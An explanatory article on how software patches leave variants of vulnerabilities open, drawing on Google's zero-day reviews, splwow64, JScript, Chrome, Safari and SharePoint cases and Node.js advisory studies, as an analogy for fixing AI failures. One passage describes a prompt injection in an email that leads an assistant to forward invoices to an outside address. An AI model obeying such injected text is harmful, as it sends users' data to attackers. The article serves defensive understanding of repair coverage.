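# Variants of patched software vulnerabilities as an analogy for fixing AI failures

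## What is a variant of a patched vulnerability, and why compare it with an AI fix?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running a program the attacker chose. The *Terminology* of the CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue such flaws, also applies the word to flaws in hardware and services. The programme gives each vulnerability a CVE number, such as CVE-2020-0986, so that different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw.

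Someone who finds a vulnerability usually reports it to the software's maker along with a proof of concept, a minimal input or program that triggers the flaw. The maker then writes a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the flaw, and releases it to users. Sometimes attackers exploit the flaw first. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available.

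Security researchers call a software flaw a variant if it shares a root cause or a bug pattern with a flaw reported earlier, but sits in another place or can be reached by another path. The root cause is the underlying error that makes the failure possible, as distinct from the path by which someone first triggered it. Zero-days are often variants, even though the name suggests something new. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) classed 17 of the 41 zero-days found in 2022 as variants of previously reported flaws.

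Suppose a program sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. A long name overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to corrupt the program. A researcher shows this on the sign-up page, and the developers make that page reject long names. If the settings page calls the same copying routine and has no such check, it contains a variant, because the routine still copies names without checking their length, which was the root cause.

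The security firm Trail of Bits publishes *variant analysis*, a set of instructions for an AI coding tool. It is based on the same idea, that one root cause usually shows up in several places, including outside the module where someone first found it.

A regression is the return of a fixed bug through a later change. The developers of Apple's browser Safari, for example, fixed a bug in 2013, a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the bug in 2022. Stone (2022) describes reading through the history of the affected code to find out when the bug was introduced, as she routinely does with zero-days. Google's table for 2022 lists regressions among the variants, but the two call for different precautions. Developers can catch a regression with a test kept from the original repair, but nobody has written a test for a variant yet.

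Maddie Stone did this work at Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days to make them harder to use. The team's terms for judging a patch come from her *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. A correct patch fixes the bug so that nobody can exploit that vulnerability any longer. A comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including the variants. A patch is complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive.

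The patch to the sign-up page can fail in either way. It is not comprehensive if it leaves the settings page unchanged. It would also be incorrect, even on the page the researcher reported, if the new check counted characters while the memory is measured in bytes. In the most common text encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes, so a name of 15 accented letters would pass the check but need 30 bytes.

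Stone (2022) complains that software makers often block only the path used in the proof of concept. Stone therefore recommends root cause analysis before anything else, because without it developers can break the demonstration and believe they have removed the flaw.

### Two flaws and three patches in splwow64

Splwow64, a small Windows helper program for printing, received both kinds of incomplete patch within about eighteen months. An older 32-bit application cannot load 64-bit printer drivers, so Windows starts splwow64, and the application sends it messages about what to print.

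Internet Explorer was one of those applications. Windows ran the browser at a low integrity level, which restricts what a process may access, so that an attacker who took over the browser through a malicious web page would still be confined to a sandbox. But splwow64 runs at medium integrity, and the browser was allowed to send it messages. An attacker who controlled the browser could therefore escape the sandbox by corrupting splwow64's memory.

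According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, a single very large function handles more than 60 types of these messages. Some of the handlers copy memory, which requires three values: where to read, where to write and how many bytes to move. In the flawed handlers, all three values came from the message, so the attacker controlled them.

Attackers used one such copy in July 2019 through a flaw labelled CVE-2019-0880, which Microsoft then patched. In May 2020 Kaspersky saw attackers using CVE-2020-0986, which gave them control of the same kind of copy in the same function. According to Stone, the differences were the message type and the positions of the three values inside the message. Securelist calls the second flaw the "twin brother" of the first and says it is a few lines of code away.

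Boris Larin, the Kaspersky researcher who analysed the attack for Securelist, found it hard to believe that the developers had missed it. His explanation was that almost every handler in the function was open to the same sort of error, so fixing a couple of copies did not help much. On this reading, the shared root cause was that the helper used addresses supplied by a less trusted program without checking them.

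The second flaw was first reported to Microsoft in December 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Microsoft Improperly Patched Exploited Windows Vulnerability*. On 9 June 2020, Microsoft released a patch that replaced pointers with offsets. A pointer is an absolute address in memory, while an offset is a distance from some starting point. Suppose the message occupies 100 bytes starting at address 5,000. Before the patch, an attacker who wanted to overwrite address 9,000 put 9,000 in the message. After the patch, the attacker put 4,000 in the message, and the program added it to 5,000 and copied the data to the same address as before.

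The change restricted attacks somewhat, because the attacker now had to work out where the message was in memory before choosing an offset. But the attacker still controlled all three values, and Stone (2020) calls the patch "incorrect" in the root cause analysis *CVE-2020-0986*.

An expert's plausible reading of a patch is weaker evidence than an attempt to defeat it. Larin, who knew the splwow64 code as well as almost anyone outside Microsoft, concluded in a September 2020 article that it was safe to assume the bug class was properly mitigated. He noted that Microsoft had also tightened the way splwow64 verified printer handles, the identifiers that a message must carry. That same month, Stone sent Microsoft a working trigger against the patched version.

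According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft acknowledged Stone's report within a day and planned to release a second patch in November, but postponed it because of problems in testing. Project Zero published the details on 23 December, when its 90-day deadline ran out. The January 2021 patch checks that every memory copy reads from and writes to the message's own buffer, the stretch of memory set aside for it. In the made-up example, address 9,000 lies outside the range from 5,000 to 5,100, so the program refuses the copy. The check applies whether the attacker gave the destination as a pointer or an offset, and whichever message type carried it. Stone calls this patch "more complete".

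In Project Zero's terms, the 2019 patch was not comprehensive, because it left the neighbouring message handler vulnerable. The June 2020 patch failed the more basic test of correctness, because it did not fix the reported bug. Stone does not call the September finding a variant, since it was that same bug. It still received two new CVE numbers (CVE-2020-17008 and CVE-2021-1648), so the number of CVEs does not exactly match the number of distinct errors.

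### Repairing a learned model

The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, depends on billions of numerical parameters. Training sets them by small adjustments, each of which makes the model's outputs score slightly better on examples. When the model later does something its developers do not want, they usually cannot find the parameters responsible and correct them by hand, as they could with a faulty piece of code. Instead, they make an AI fix, which is a change to the model's training, instructions or filters in response to an observed failure.

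Suppose an AI assistant reads its user's email, and one message contains a line telling it to forward all invoices to an outside address. The assistant forwards them. That line is a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

They can train the model further by collecting emails on which it failed, pairing each with the response they would have wanted, and adjusting the parameters again. In the simplest version, training lowers the average of −log p(y | x) over the collected pairs, where x is the email, y is the wanted response and p is the probability the model assigns to that response. The average includes only the collected pairs, but the model's behaviour on all other emails changes too, because the same parameters produce it. The formula does not specify how that behaviour changes. The model may learn to disregard instructions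 in emails generally, or it may learn to treat the word "invoice" as suspicious. It may also become worse at its job and start ignoring things the user did ask for.

A second option is a filter, a separate program that inspects what goes into the model or what comes out and blocks whatever looks dangerous. The filter is often a learned model itself, which gives each email a score and blocks those above some threshold. The assistant is unchanged, so it responds to any email that gets past the filter as it did before. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail. If the developers trained the filter on the emails they had collected, they have to ask the same questions about it as they would about the retrained model.

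The quickest repair is to change the instructions, the standing text that developers place ahead of every conversation. In minutes, they can add a sentence telling the assistant to treat the contents of emails as information and never as commands. The sentence covers every prompt injection anyone could send, but it may not stop them all, because it only makes the wanted behaviour more likely. Microsoft's January 2021 check was also a general rule, but the processor carries it out on each copy. Developers can use all three repairs together, and one may stop an attack that another misses.

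### The shared question

Engineers who patch software and developers who retrain a model have both seen a few failures and want to remove a larger set that they have not seen. In both cases, the question is whether a repair based on the few also removes the rest.

For the email assistant, the rest might include the same command in French, in a calendar invitation, or split across two messages that each look harmless. The original email is roughly like a proof of concept, and resending it after the fix gives little reassurance. In the splwow64 case, Stone had to adapt Kaspersky's proof of concept to the new message format before it worked on the patched program, so an engineer who only reran the old one could have concluded that the flaw was gone. A more informative test uses held-out variants, which are cases related to the observed failure that the developers kept out of the data they used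 to make the fix.

The comparison does not assume that a model contains anything like the unchecked copy in splwow64, which is a separate and harder question. Researchers can measure which related failures a fix prevents without knowing why it misses others, although knowing the cause makes the fix's coverage much easier to predict.

How much variants matter depends on how much harm a failure does. If a shop's chatbot misstates the opening hours, the developers can correct each mistake as it appears, because each one does little harm and gives them another training example. A high-stakes failure is so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable, such as a model giving a capable group the missing steps for a biological weapon. Developers cannot wait for each variant of such a failure to appear in use before fixing it. They have to work from tests, near misses and milder failures of the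 same kind, and the fix has to work on cases nobody has seen yet, including those that attackers search for.

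## How many exploited zero-days are variants of earlier bugs?

By Google's counts, between a quarter and a half of exploited zero-days are variants of earlier bugs, depending on the period. The company publishes a yearly review of the zero-days that defenders caught attackers using. Its reviews of 2020 and 2022 each include a table of those its analysts judged to be variants, and Stone (2022) gave an interim count in mid-2022.

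| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of earlier bugs | Share | Variants of bugs that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% | 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | 8 |

The two rows for 2022 overlap, since the annual table includes all nine variants from the June count. Subtracting the June row from the annual row leaves eight variants among 23 zero-days, or 35%. This figure is not reliable for the rest of the year because Stone wrote "at least nine" in June, and the analysts may have recognised some earlier cases as variants only later.

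The last column matters because an attack in progress is the clearest warning a software maker can get. Of the eight cases in that column for 2022, seven were variants of zero-days from 2021 and one was a variant of a zero-day from 2020. Eight of 41 is 19.5%, though Google reports it as "more than 20%". The same passage gives the figure of over 40% as being for 2020, evidently a mistake for 2022.

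In 2020 the two cases were the splwow64 flaw and a flaw in Internet Explorer. The Internet Explorer flaw was the fourth of its kind in little more than a year, and Stone (2020) reports that Google attributed all four attacks to the same group. A group like that can produce variants with little effort. Stone told MIT Technology Review (*Google says it’s too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, 2021) that someone who understands one of these bugs can change a few lines and have another working zero-day.

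### Two lists that do not add up

Stone's review of 2020 also lists three exploited flaws that the software makers did not fix properly. Some press reports added these three to the six variants. According to SANS's *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 5 February 2021* (2021), more than a third of the year's 24 zero-days were variants or had incomplete patches, which is consistent with a combined count of nine (37.5%). Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect Software Fixes Failing to Shut Out Attackers* (2021) likewise described the six variants and then "another three" badly patched flaws.

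But the Internet Explorer and splwow64 flaws are on both lists, so the lists contain seven different flaws in total. One of them, in Google's Chrome browser, may not have been a zero-day. Researchers reported it and Google patched it in November 2019, and Project Zero found the attackers' exploit three months later. Stone could say only that attackers might have used it before the patch.

A flaw can be on both lists because analysts compare a zero-day with earlier bugs to decide whether it is a variant, but look at what could still go wrong after its own patch to decide whether that patch was adequate.

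### How much judgement goes into a count

Project Zero began studying exploited zero-days systematically in mid-2019. It records them in a public spreadsheet, tries to find the root cause of each, and then looks for earlier bugs with the same cause or pattern. Google publishes the results and invites criticism, so outsiders can check the tables case by case and see how many entries depend on a decision that another analyst might have made differently.

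Stone had doubts about some of the six cases from 2020. One is a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser. She doubted that anyone had really exploited it, because neither she nor, as far as she knew, anyone at Mozilla had found a way to trigger it without shutting down the process under attack. She kept it in the count because Mozilla's advisory listed it as exploited.

Another is a flaw in how Apple's software read fonts. It closely resembled one that a researcher had reported to Microsoft in 2014, because both companies had copied the same code from Adobe more than 20 years earlier. Stone calls it a variant but says it is not clear that anyone should have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix. This weakens her claim that more thorough investigation and patching could have prevented one in four of the year's zero-days. Without the Firefox case the count would be five of 23, and without the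 Apple case as well, four of 23, or 17%.

The 2022 table also uses a broad notion of an earlier bug. Two of its 17 entries are regressions, and counting only true variants would give 15 of 41, or 37%. For a Firefox flaw, the earlier bug was a crash that Mozilla had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. For a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Safari, it was a 2016 bug that a failed test revealed. One entry pairs a 2022 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server with a CVE number from 2023, so readers can't tell from the table alone which came first.

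The analysts also raised their count during the year, only because they had learned more and not because the attacks had changed. In June, Stone marked four of her nine variants as relatives of zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2021. The annual table marks six of the same nine. One of the two additions is a flaw in Confluence, a program that companies use for shared documents. Both tables list the same earlier relative for it, but only the annual table marks that relative as exploited. The other addition is a flaw in an Android graphics driver. For this one, the June table mentions only the same bug in another part of Linux, while the annual table names a flaw that attackers had used the year before.

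The total number of exploited zero-days depends on whether it includes flaws that a component's maker has fixed but phone manufacturers have not. The fix can take months to reach phones, and until then attackers can use the publicly known flaw as effectively as a zero-day. Google says it has counted some of these flaws as zero-days in the past and calls them a grey area.

### What the sample leaves out

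A zero-day is counted only if someone notices the attack and discloses it. TechRadar's *Google flags several major zero-day security threats* (2020) quotes Project Zero as saying that if all defenders stopped looking, it would seem that nobody was exploiting zero-days any more. Zero-click attacks are especially hard to notice because they need no action from the victim, often leave no visible sign and can be over very quickly. Google's review of 2022 lists no zero-click attacks detected that year, although its analysts knew that attackers had such exploits and were using them.

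The zero-days missing from the table probably differ from those in it. A defender who has just studied one bug knows what its variants look like and may search for them. An attacker with an entirely new flaw may save it for a few valuable targets, where it is less likely to be discovered. Both effects would make variants look more common than they are among all zero-days, but nobody can measure by how much without a sample of undetected attacks.

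The samples are also small. In 2020, one case more or less would have changed the share by four percentage points. If each year's zero-days were a random draw from a much larger pool, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 45% for 2020 and from about 28% to 57% for 2022. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of 100 such draws. The two ranges overlap considerably, so the counts are weak evidence that the underlying share rose. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the cases are neither a random draw nor independent of one another. For example, a single group that keeps returning to one kind of flaw can add an entry year after year, as the attackers of Internet Explorer did.

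Google's figures also have no base rate. They give this fraction:

exploited zero-days that are variants ÷ all exploited zero-days

Someone who wants to know how often patches fail needs a different one:

patches followed by an exploited variant ÷ all patches

The share of zero-days that are variants can be much larger than the share of patches that are followed by an exploited variant. If software makers patched 10,000 vulnerabilities (an invented number) and 17 of them came back as exploited variants, only 0.17% of the patches would have failed in this way, even though 41% of the year's zero-days were variants. A developer judging a repair to a program or an AI model would want to know the share of patches that fail, which can't be calculated from Google's tables.

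These figures also don't show whether attackers favour variants. To find out, we would need to know what share of all newly reported vulnerabilities, exploited or not, are variants of earlier recorded bugs. If that share were also about 40%, attackers would be finding the same mix of bugs as everyone else.

### Why did the share rise from 2020 to 2022?

Google's review of 2022 offers four possible explanations:

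- defenders have become better at recognising that a zero-day is a variant
- defenders have become better at detecting attacks that use variants
- attackers are exploiting more variants
- software makers are fixing vulnerabilities less comprehensively, which leaves more variants to exploit

Google thinks all four explanations probably contributed to the rise. If the first two account for it, attackers may be behaving as they did in 2020, and only the measurement has improved. The change from four to six marked cases between June and the annual review is a small example of the first explanation. Either the third or the fourth would mean that users are in more danger, but only the fourth would mean that patches have become worse.

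Analysts could test the first explanation by re-examining the 24 zero-days of 2020 with the knowledge and methods of 2022. If they found nine or ten variants instead of six, most of the apparent rise would disappear. The other three explanations are harder to tell apart because they all depend on attacks or flaws that nobody has seen.

The share of variants can also rise because other zero-days become rarer. The total fell from 69 zero-days in 2021 to 41 in 2022, and Google attributes part of the fall to browser makers making their products harder to exploit. If such defences had prevented ten more attacks with unrelated bugs, the 17 variants would have made up 55% of the 2022 total instead of 41%. Google also warns against reading too much into the totals, because they can rise when security improves. Quick patching, for example, can force attackers to use more zero-days to keep the same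 access.

The variants still matter even if the trend is an artefact. In 2022, attackers exploited at least a dozen flaws that closely resembled bugs already on record, and Google is right that the number able to reach users was not falling.

### After 2022

The variant count for 2022 appears to be the latest that Google has published. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We’re All in this Together*, report 97 zero-days for 2023 but no variant share. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gives the total for that year. Charrier and colleagues' review of 2025 counts 90 zero-days and sorts them by product, attacker and type of flaw, with memory-handling errors making up roughly 35%. A type is a much wider category than a variant, however, and the review does not say how many of the 90 were variants of earlier bugs.

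The old share can't be applied to the new totals because Google changed how it counts. For the review of 2023, its Threat Analysis Group, which had taken over the zero-day work from Project Zero, merged its records with those of Mandiant, a security company that Google had bought. The merged records contain 62 zero-days for 2022, where the earlier review had 41. If all 41 are among the 62, the share of variants for 2022 could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 21 additions were variants, to 61%, if all of them were, and no published analysis narrows that range.

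The totals rise as investigators discover old attacks. Google's count for 2023 went from 97 to 98 and then to 100 in successive reviews, and its count for 2024 went from 75 to 78. The mix of targets has also changed. In 2025, 48% of the zero-days were in business products, such as firewalls and other network equipment. Many of these devices cannot run the software that defenders use to detect intrusions, so Charrier and colleagues believe their count for equipment at the edge of a network is too low.

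Newer evidence suggests that variants remain a problem, but it does not include a count. In *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, describes "narrow patching" as a prevalent issue. By this it means that software makers deal with the immediate threat and give too little thought to the wider weakness behind it.

### Repeat advisories in Node.js packages

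*x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, October 2026) provides more recent numbers on a related question. It examines security advisories, the public notices that announce vulnerabilities, for Node.js packages. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, often on servers, and a package is code that other developers can reuse. The study covers four types of flaw in which data from an attacker reaches a sensitive operation. In path traversal, for example, the attacker supplies a file name that leads the program to a file it was not supposed to open.

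For each advisory, the researchers obtained or generated a proof of concept and ran it against the vulnerable version of the package. An automated analysis then rejected proofs of concept that only appeared to work, for instance because they themselves created the file that was supposed to show that the attack had succeeded. The researchers inspected 100 of those that passed all their checks and found every one valid. Their trend figures use a somewhat larger set of 1,397 advisories, because for these the researchers did not require the program to trace the attacker's data all the way to the sensitive operation.

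They call an advisory a recurrence if it meets these conditions:

- an earlier advisory reported the same type of flaw in the same package
- the new flaw affects a version released after developers had patched the earlier one
- that patch stops the earlier proof of concept

Recurrences made up between 1% and 10% of each year's advisories through 2024. The share rose to 14% in 2025 and 45% in 2026 (125 of 278 advisories through July). Much of the jump comes from OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. It had 56 advisories in 2026, and 50 of them were recurrences. Without OpenClaw, the 2026 share is 34% (75 of 222), still more than three times the share in any year through 2024.

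This measure is looser than "variant". Suppose developers fix a path traversal flaw in a package's picture-upload code, and five years later someone finds another in its report-download code, which a different person wrote with a different mistake. The second flaw counts as a recurrence. It would also be a variant if both features relied on the same faulty routine for checking file names. However, the researchers did not look for a shared cause, and they point out that two advisories may concern quite different code.

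Larger packages will have more recurrences even if patches don't get worse, because they have more places for a second, unrelated flaw of the same type. The packages in the advisories did become much larger. Their median size was about 6,100 lines of code in 2026, counting each package only once, compared with about 250 in 2021 and 2022.

The measure is stricter in other ways, because it misses variants in a different package and variants that the advisory database files under another type of flaw. It also covers a different population from Google's, since most flaws in packages are reported without any sign that attackers have used them. The 45% is therefore not a continuation of Google's series of 25% and 41%.

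AI-assisted auditing may explain part of the rise. People usually report one bug at a time, but an AI system can search an entire library and find several flaws that have been there for years. If the library had an advisory for the same type of flaw in 2020, each flaw found in 2026 may count as a recurrence, even though no developer has made a new mistake. The timing of recurrences in established libraries fits this explanation. Afonso and colleagues measured the time since the previous advisory for 42 recurrences in these libraries from the start of 2025 onward, and the median was 2.8 years. The gap was longer than a year in 25 cases, and 20 of those 25 advisories appeared between February and May 2026. Two libraries, handlebars and vm2, each received five advisories within four days, which is consistent with an audit of the whole library.

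The pattern differs for AI agents and tools, whose 61 recurrences followed the previous advisory by a median of 11 days. Afonso and colleagues mention that coding assistants may be producing new insecure code as quickly as developers fix the old code, or that many people may be inspecting popular new software at the same time. They stress that their data cannot establish AI-assisted programming or AI-assisted auditing as a cause.

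Even if audits explain the whole rise, older patches may still have been incomplete. A flaw that went undiscovered in a library for years may already have been there when developers fixed a related one. If so, a wider search at the time might have found it. Checking this would require comparing each pair of flaws and finding out when the second one entered the code.

The same study comes closer than Google's reviews to measuring the share of patches that fail. The researchers reran each proof of concept on the patched version of the package, where they could find and install one. It still worked in 94 of 906 cases, or about 10%. Some of these are probably clerical errors, such as an advisory that names the wrong version as safe. When the researchers tried the 94 on the latest release of each package, two packages were still exploitable, although every advisory listed those releases as safe.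 One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

The other 812 patches passed a fairly easy test, one that Microsoft's failed splwow64 patch of June 2020 would have passed too.

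## Why do patches leave variants open?

Developers often leave a variant open because they fix a specific example and not the underlying error. Sometimes they understand the error but make a mistake in the fix, or fix it correctly and undo the fix years later. Histories of individual bugs show how this happens, and studies of open-source software give a rough idea of how often.

### Blocking one path at a time

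The four Internet Explorer zero-days that Google attributed to a single group were all in JScript, an old script engine that Microsoft left on by default in Internet Explorer 11. A script creates objects in memory, and the engine's garbage collector frees the memory of objects the script can no longer use. To do this safely, the collector has to track every variable that might still point to an object. JScript's collector missed some of them, so it could free an object's memory while a variable still pointed there. An attacker who then filled that memory with other data could make the engine treat the data as the old object.

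Most of the untracked variables were in callbacks, which are functions that a script supplies and the engine calls in the middle of an operation such as sorting a list. Stone traces the series:

| Flaw | Became known | What the collector failed to track |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | December 2018 | a variable in a callback that checks how two objects are related |
| CVE-2019-1367 | September 2019 | the list of arguments in a sorting callback |
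| CVE-2019-1429 | November 2019 | the same list in a callback that converts an object to text |
| CVE-2020-0674 | January 2020 | arguments that the sorting callback refers to by name |
| CVE-2020-0968 | April 2020 | a temporary piece of text while the engine adds two objects |

Microsoft's September 2019 patch did not even stop the proof of concept for the flaw it was meant to fix. The November patch did, and it also closed the path through text conversion. Two months later the attackers were using the sorting callback again, with a trigger that differed from September's only in how it referred to the argument. They used the same method each time to turn the flaw into control of the browser, so a new path was nearly all they needed. Microsoft first marked the April flaw as exploited but withdrew that label a day later, which is why the series contains five flaws but only four zero-days.

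Stone argues that a comprehensive fix at the start would have forced the attackers to work harder or find new bugs. That fix would probably have taken much more work than any of the individual patches, because the developers would have had to check every place where JScript holds a value while a script can run. Developers who checked only the arguments of callbacks would have missed the April flaw, which involved a value that the engine itself had created.

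Developers of Windows and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, later made the same kind of mistake. Stone reports that in two of the zero-days from the first half of 2022, they had blocked the route that the earlier proof of concept took through the program, but attackers reached the original flaw by another route.

### Relying on a false assumption

The "Infinity" bug came from the way Chrome's JavaScript engine speeds up loops. Before running a loop, the engine predicts what type of value the loop's counter can hold and generates faster code for that type. If the prediction is wrong, the program handles one type of data as another. This error, called type confusion, sometimes lets a skilled attacker corrupt memory.

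The engine's integer type includes +∞ and −∞ but excludes NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation with no meaningful answer. Adding two members of the type can therefore produce something outside it:

(+∞) + (−∞) = NaN

A counter that starts at −∞ and increases by +∞ stops being an integer after one step, although the engine predicted it would remain one.

In its November 2019 patch, Google added a check for NaN. The developers assumed the counter could become NaN only if its starting value plus the step gave NaN. But a program can change the step during the loop. A counter that starts at 0 with a step of −∞ passes the check, since 0 + (−∞) is −∞, not NaN. If the step then changes to +∞, the next addition is −∞ + ∞, which gives NaN.

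Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero noticed this in February 2020, when he looked more closely at the patch after finding that attackers had an exploit for the bug. Stone says an attacker could have made the whole exploit work again by changing a couple of lines.

Google's second patch was more cautious. It made the engine drop the prediction as soon as the step might be infinite, whether or not the step changed. However, the patch introduced another vulnerability, which gave attackers a wider choice of type confusions than before. A broader repair can close more paths and still make things worse, because the new code can contain flaws of its own.

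### Checking too little or too late

To fix a flaw in the part of iOS that manages the display, Apple required a size to be below a maximum. But it set no minimum, which left open a variant that Stone lists among the zero-days attackers exploited in 2022.

Linux developers made a similar mistake when they set an upper limit but no lower one. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, describe a flaw in the XFS file system, where a count read from disk could be too large. The developers added a maximum. But the disk format treated the count as a number that is never negative, while the program stored it in a variable that could be negative. In 32 bits, 4,294,967,295 and −1 have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so the program could treat a huge count as −1, which is below the maximum and passes the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later by changing the variable's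 type.

FreeType, a library that Chrome and many other programs use to draw fonts, sets aside memory for the small images that some fonts contain. It calculated the amount by multiplying an image's height by the number of bytes in each row. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that the product could be too large for the variable that held it. The number then wrapped round to a small one, and FreeType set aside too little memory. The developers added a check that rejected images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high, but the check came too late.

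FreeType's developers placed the check on image dimensions after the step that copied those dimensions from 32-bit into 16-bit variables. A 16-bit variable can hold only the remainder after division by 65,536, so an image 65,636 pixels wide appeared to be 100 pixels wide and passed the check. FreeType then set aside memory for 100 pixels per row but read in the full image. Attackers were exploiting this in 2020. The developers fixed it by applying the same limit to the original dimensions, before copying them. Stone notes that this would have prevented both flaws if they had done it in 2014.

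This sort of mistake is hard to spot in a review because the limit was right. A reviewer who looked only at the added lines would have seen a sensible check. To find the problem, they would have had to ask where the numbers came from and whether anything had altered them on the way.

### Undoing a good repair

The Safari bug that came back in 2022 is different because the original developers did almost everything right. Stone (2022) reconstructs what happened from the browser's change history.

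Safari saves some data about each page in the browsing history. It counts how many parts of the program are using that data and frees the memory when none are. In 2013 Glazunov reported that one part read the data without adding itself to the count. A script could replace the data during the read, and the browser would then free memory it was still using. The developers made every function that called this code add itself to the count, including one the report had not mentioned, which scrolls within a page. They also added a test, explained the change in writing and restricted what scripts could do while the browser was reading the data.

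The protection disappeared in two steps. In October 2016, a developer revising error handling also tidied up the history code, and the function that supplied the saved data stopped passing it on in counted form. In December, someone working on the scrolling function saw that its callers no longer seemed to need the count and removed it there too. Stone finds the December decision understandable, given the state of the code by then, but can't explain the October change. The October update touched 40 files and the December one 95, with more than 2,000 added or deleted lines in each update, and Stone doubts that any reviewer could have worked out the security implications of every change.

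In 2013 the developers fixed both the reported bug and a variant in the scrolling function, but their test covered only the path in the original report. When the variant alone returned, the test did not catch it, and it stayed in Safari for five years. The restrictions on scripts, which were still in place, would also have stopped the test from triggering the bug. To reproduce the flaw, Stone and Glazunov had to find another moment at which a script could interrupt the browser.

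### SharePoint in July 2025

SharePoint Server is Microsoft software that organisations run on their own machines to share documents. In July 2025 Microsoft released updates for two flaws in it. One let an attacker run programs on the server (CVE-2025-49704), and the other allowed spoofing, or posing as someone trusted (CVE-2025-49706). Neowin's *Microsoft releases detailed patch guidance for every SharePoint server remote vulnerability* (2025) dates the release to 8 July.

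On 19 July, Microsoft warned that attackers were exploiting a new flaw, CVE-2025-53770. In that first warning, preserved in GCVE's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft called the flaw a variant of CVE-2025-49706 and said that it had no patch yet. In the current version of its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft describes the attacks as using vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update".

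According to The Hacker News (2025), the new flaw arose because SharePoint rebuilt program objects from untrusted data. Microsoft began releasing fuller updates on 20 July, 12 days after the first ones, and the update for the 2016 edition followed a day later. Microsoft also told customers to replace their servers' cryptographic keys, presumably because an attacker who had already copied the keys could still use them even after the updates were installed.

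Microsoft does not explain in its guidance what the first updates missed, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the developers blocked a single path, relied on a false assumption or did something else. It is also unclear which new flaw bypassed which fix. In a later statement, quoted in TipRanks' *Microsoft accuses two Chinese state actors of exploiting SharePoint* (2025), Microsoft described a different flaw, CVE-2025-53771, as the one that bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-49706. The case still shows how little time a software maker can have to discover that a patch is incomplete, because attackers were getting past this one within 11 days.

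### How often do patches fail?

These cases became famous because attackers exploited the flaws, so they are weak evidence about ordinary patches. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They found that 7% of the fixes were incomplete and that nearly 5% harmed the software in some way.

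Qi and colleagues started from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds details to CVE records. They found 25,113 vulnerabilities with public patches for open-source software, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. Three security researchers classified these by hand. In 641 cases an earlier patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. The reasons for having several patches were often harmless, however. In 830 cases the developers were applying the fix to different versions of a program or to related projects, and in 128 the extra patches contained material such as documentation or tests. A vulnerability could fall into more than one category.

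| Study | Sample | Fix incomplete or ineffective | Fix caused new trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | over 4,000 fixes | 7% | nearly 5% |
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 vulnerabilities | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Afonso and colleagues | 906 patches to Node.js packages | 10% | not measured |

The percentages for Qi and colleagues are the 641 and 119 cases divided by all 25,113 vulnerabilities. They are probably too low, because the researchers could recognise a failed patch only if its correction appeared under the same CVE number. Microsoft's corrections for JScript and splwow64 received new numbers, so a study with this design would have missed them. The records can also be wrong. When a user pointed out that one entry linked to the wrong patch, the developer replied that they cared about fixing problems and not much about bookkeeping.

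Afonso and colleagues avoided this dependence on records by running the proofs of concept. Apart from clerical errors, they may sometimes have tested the wrong change, because when an advisory named no patched version, they searched the developers' notes for words such as "fix" and "security". Such mistakes are less likely to explain the two packages that were still exploitable in their latest release. Nobody had publicly recorded that those patches failed, so a study based on records would have counted both as successes.

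The three percentages include patches that failed on the reported bug itself and don't count variants that nobody has found yet, so the true share of patches that leave a variant open could be higher or lower than any of them. Even so, patches clearly fail often enough that a developer shouldn't assume one has worked.

### What went wrong in Linux

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, searched 17 bug trackers and databases for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whose descriptions included words such as "incomplete" or "incorrect". Of the 26 failed repairs they found, 11 missed some of the affected places in the code, and the other 15 were wrong or introduced a new flaw.

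The researchers identify three causes:

- **The developers treated a symptom.** In one case they tried to stop a crash that occurred when the program followed an empty pointer. The real problem was that two operations could interfere with each other, and the second patch made one wait for the other.
- **They overlooked similar code.** One patch corrected the same mistake in several of Linux's file systems but left out tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.
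- **They understood the flaw but made a mistake in the repair.** In one patch, a developer who needed to clear two fields cleared the same one twice, because of a slip in a name. The other field could still leak leftover data from memory, and it took more than four years for anyone to correct it.

Of the three causes, only overlooking similar code produces variants in the ordinary sense. The other two usually leave the original flaw in place or create a different one, so searching for similar code would not have prevented either outcome.

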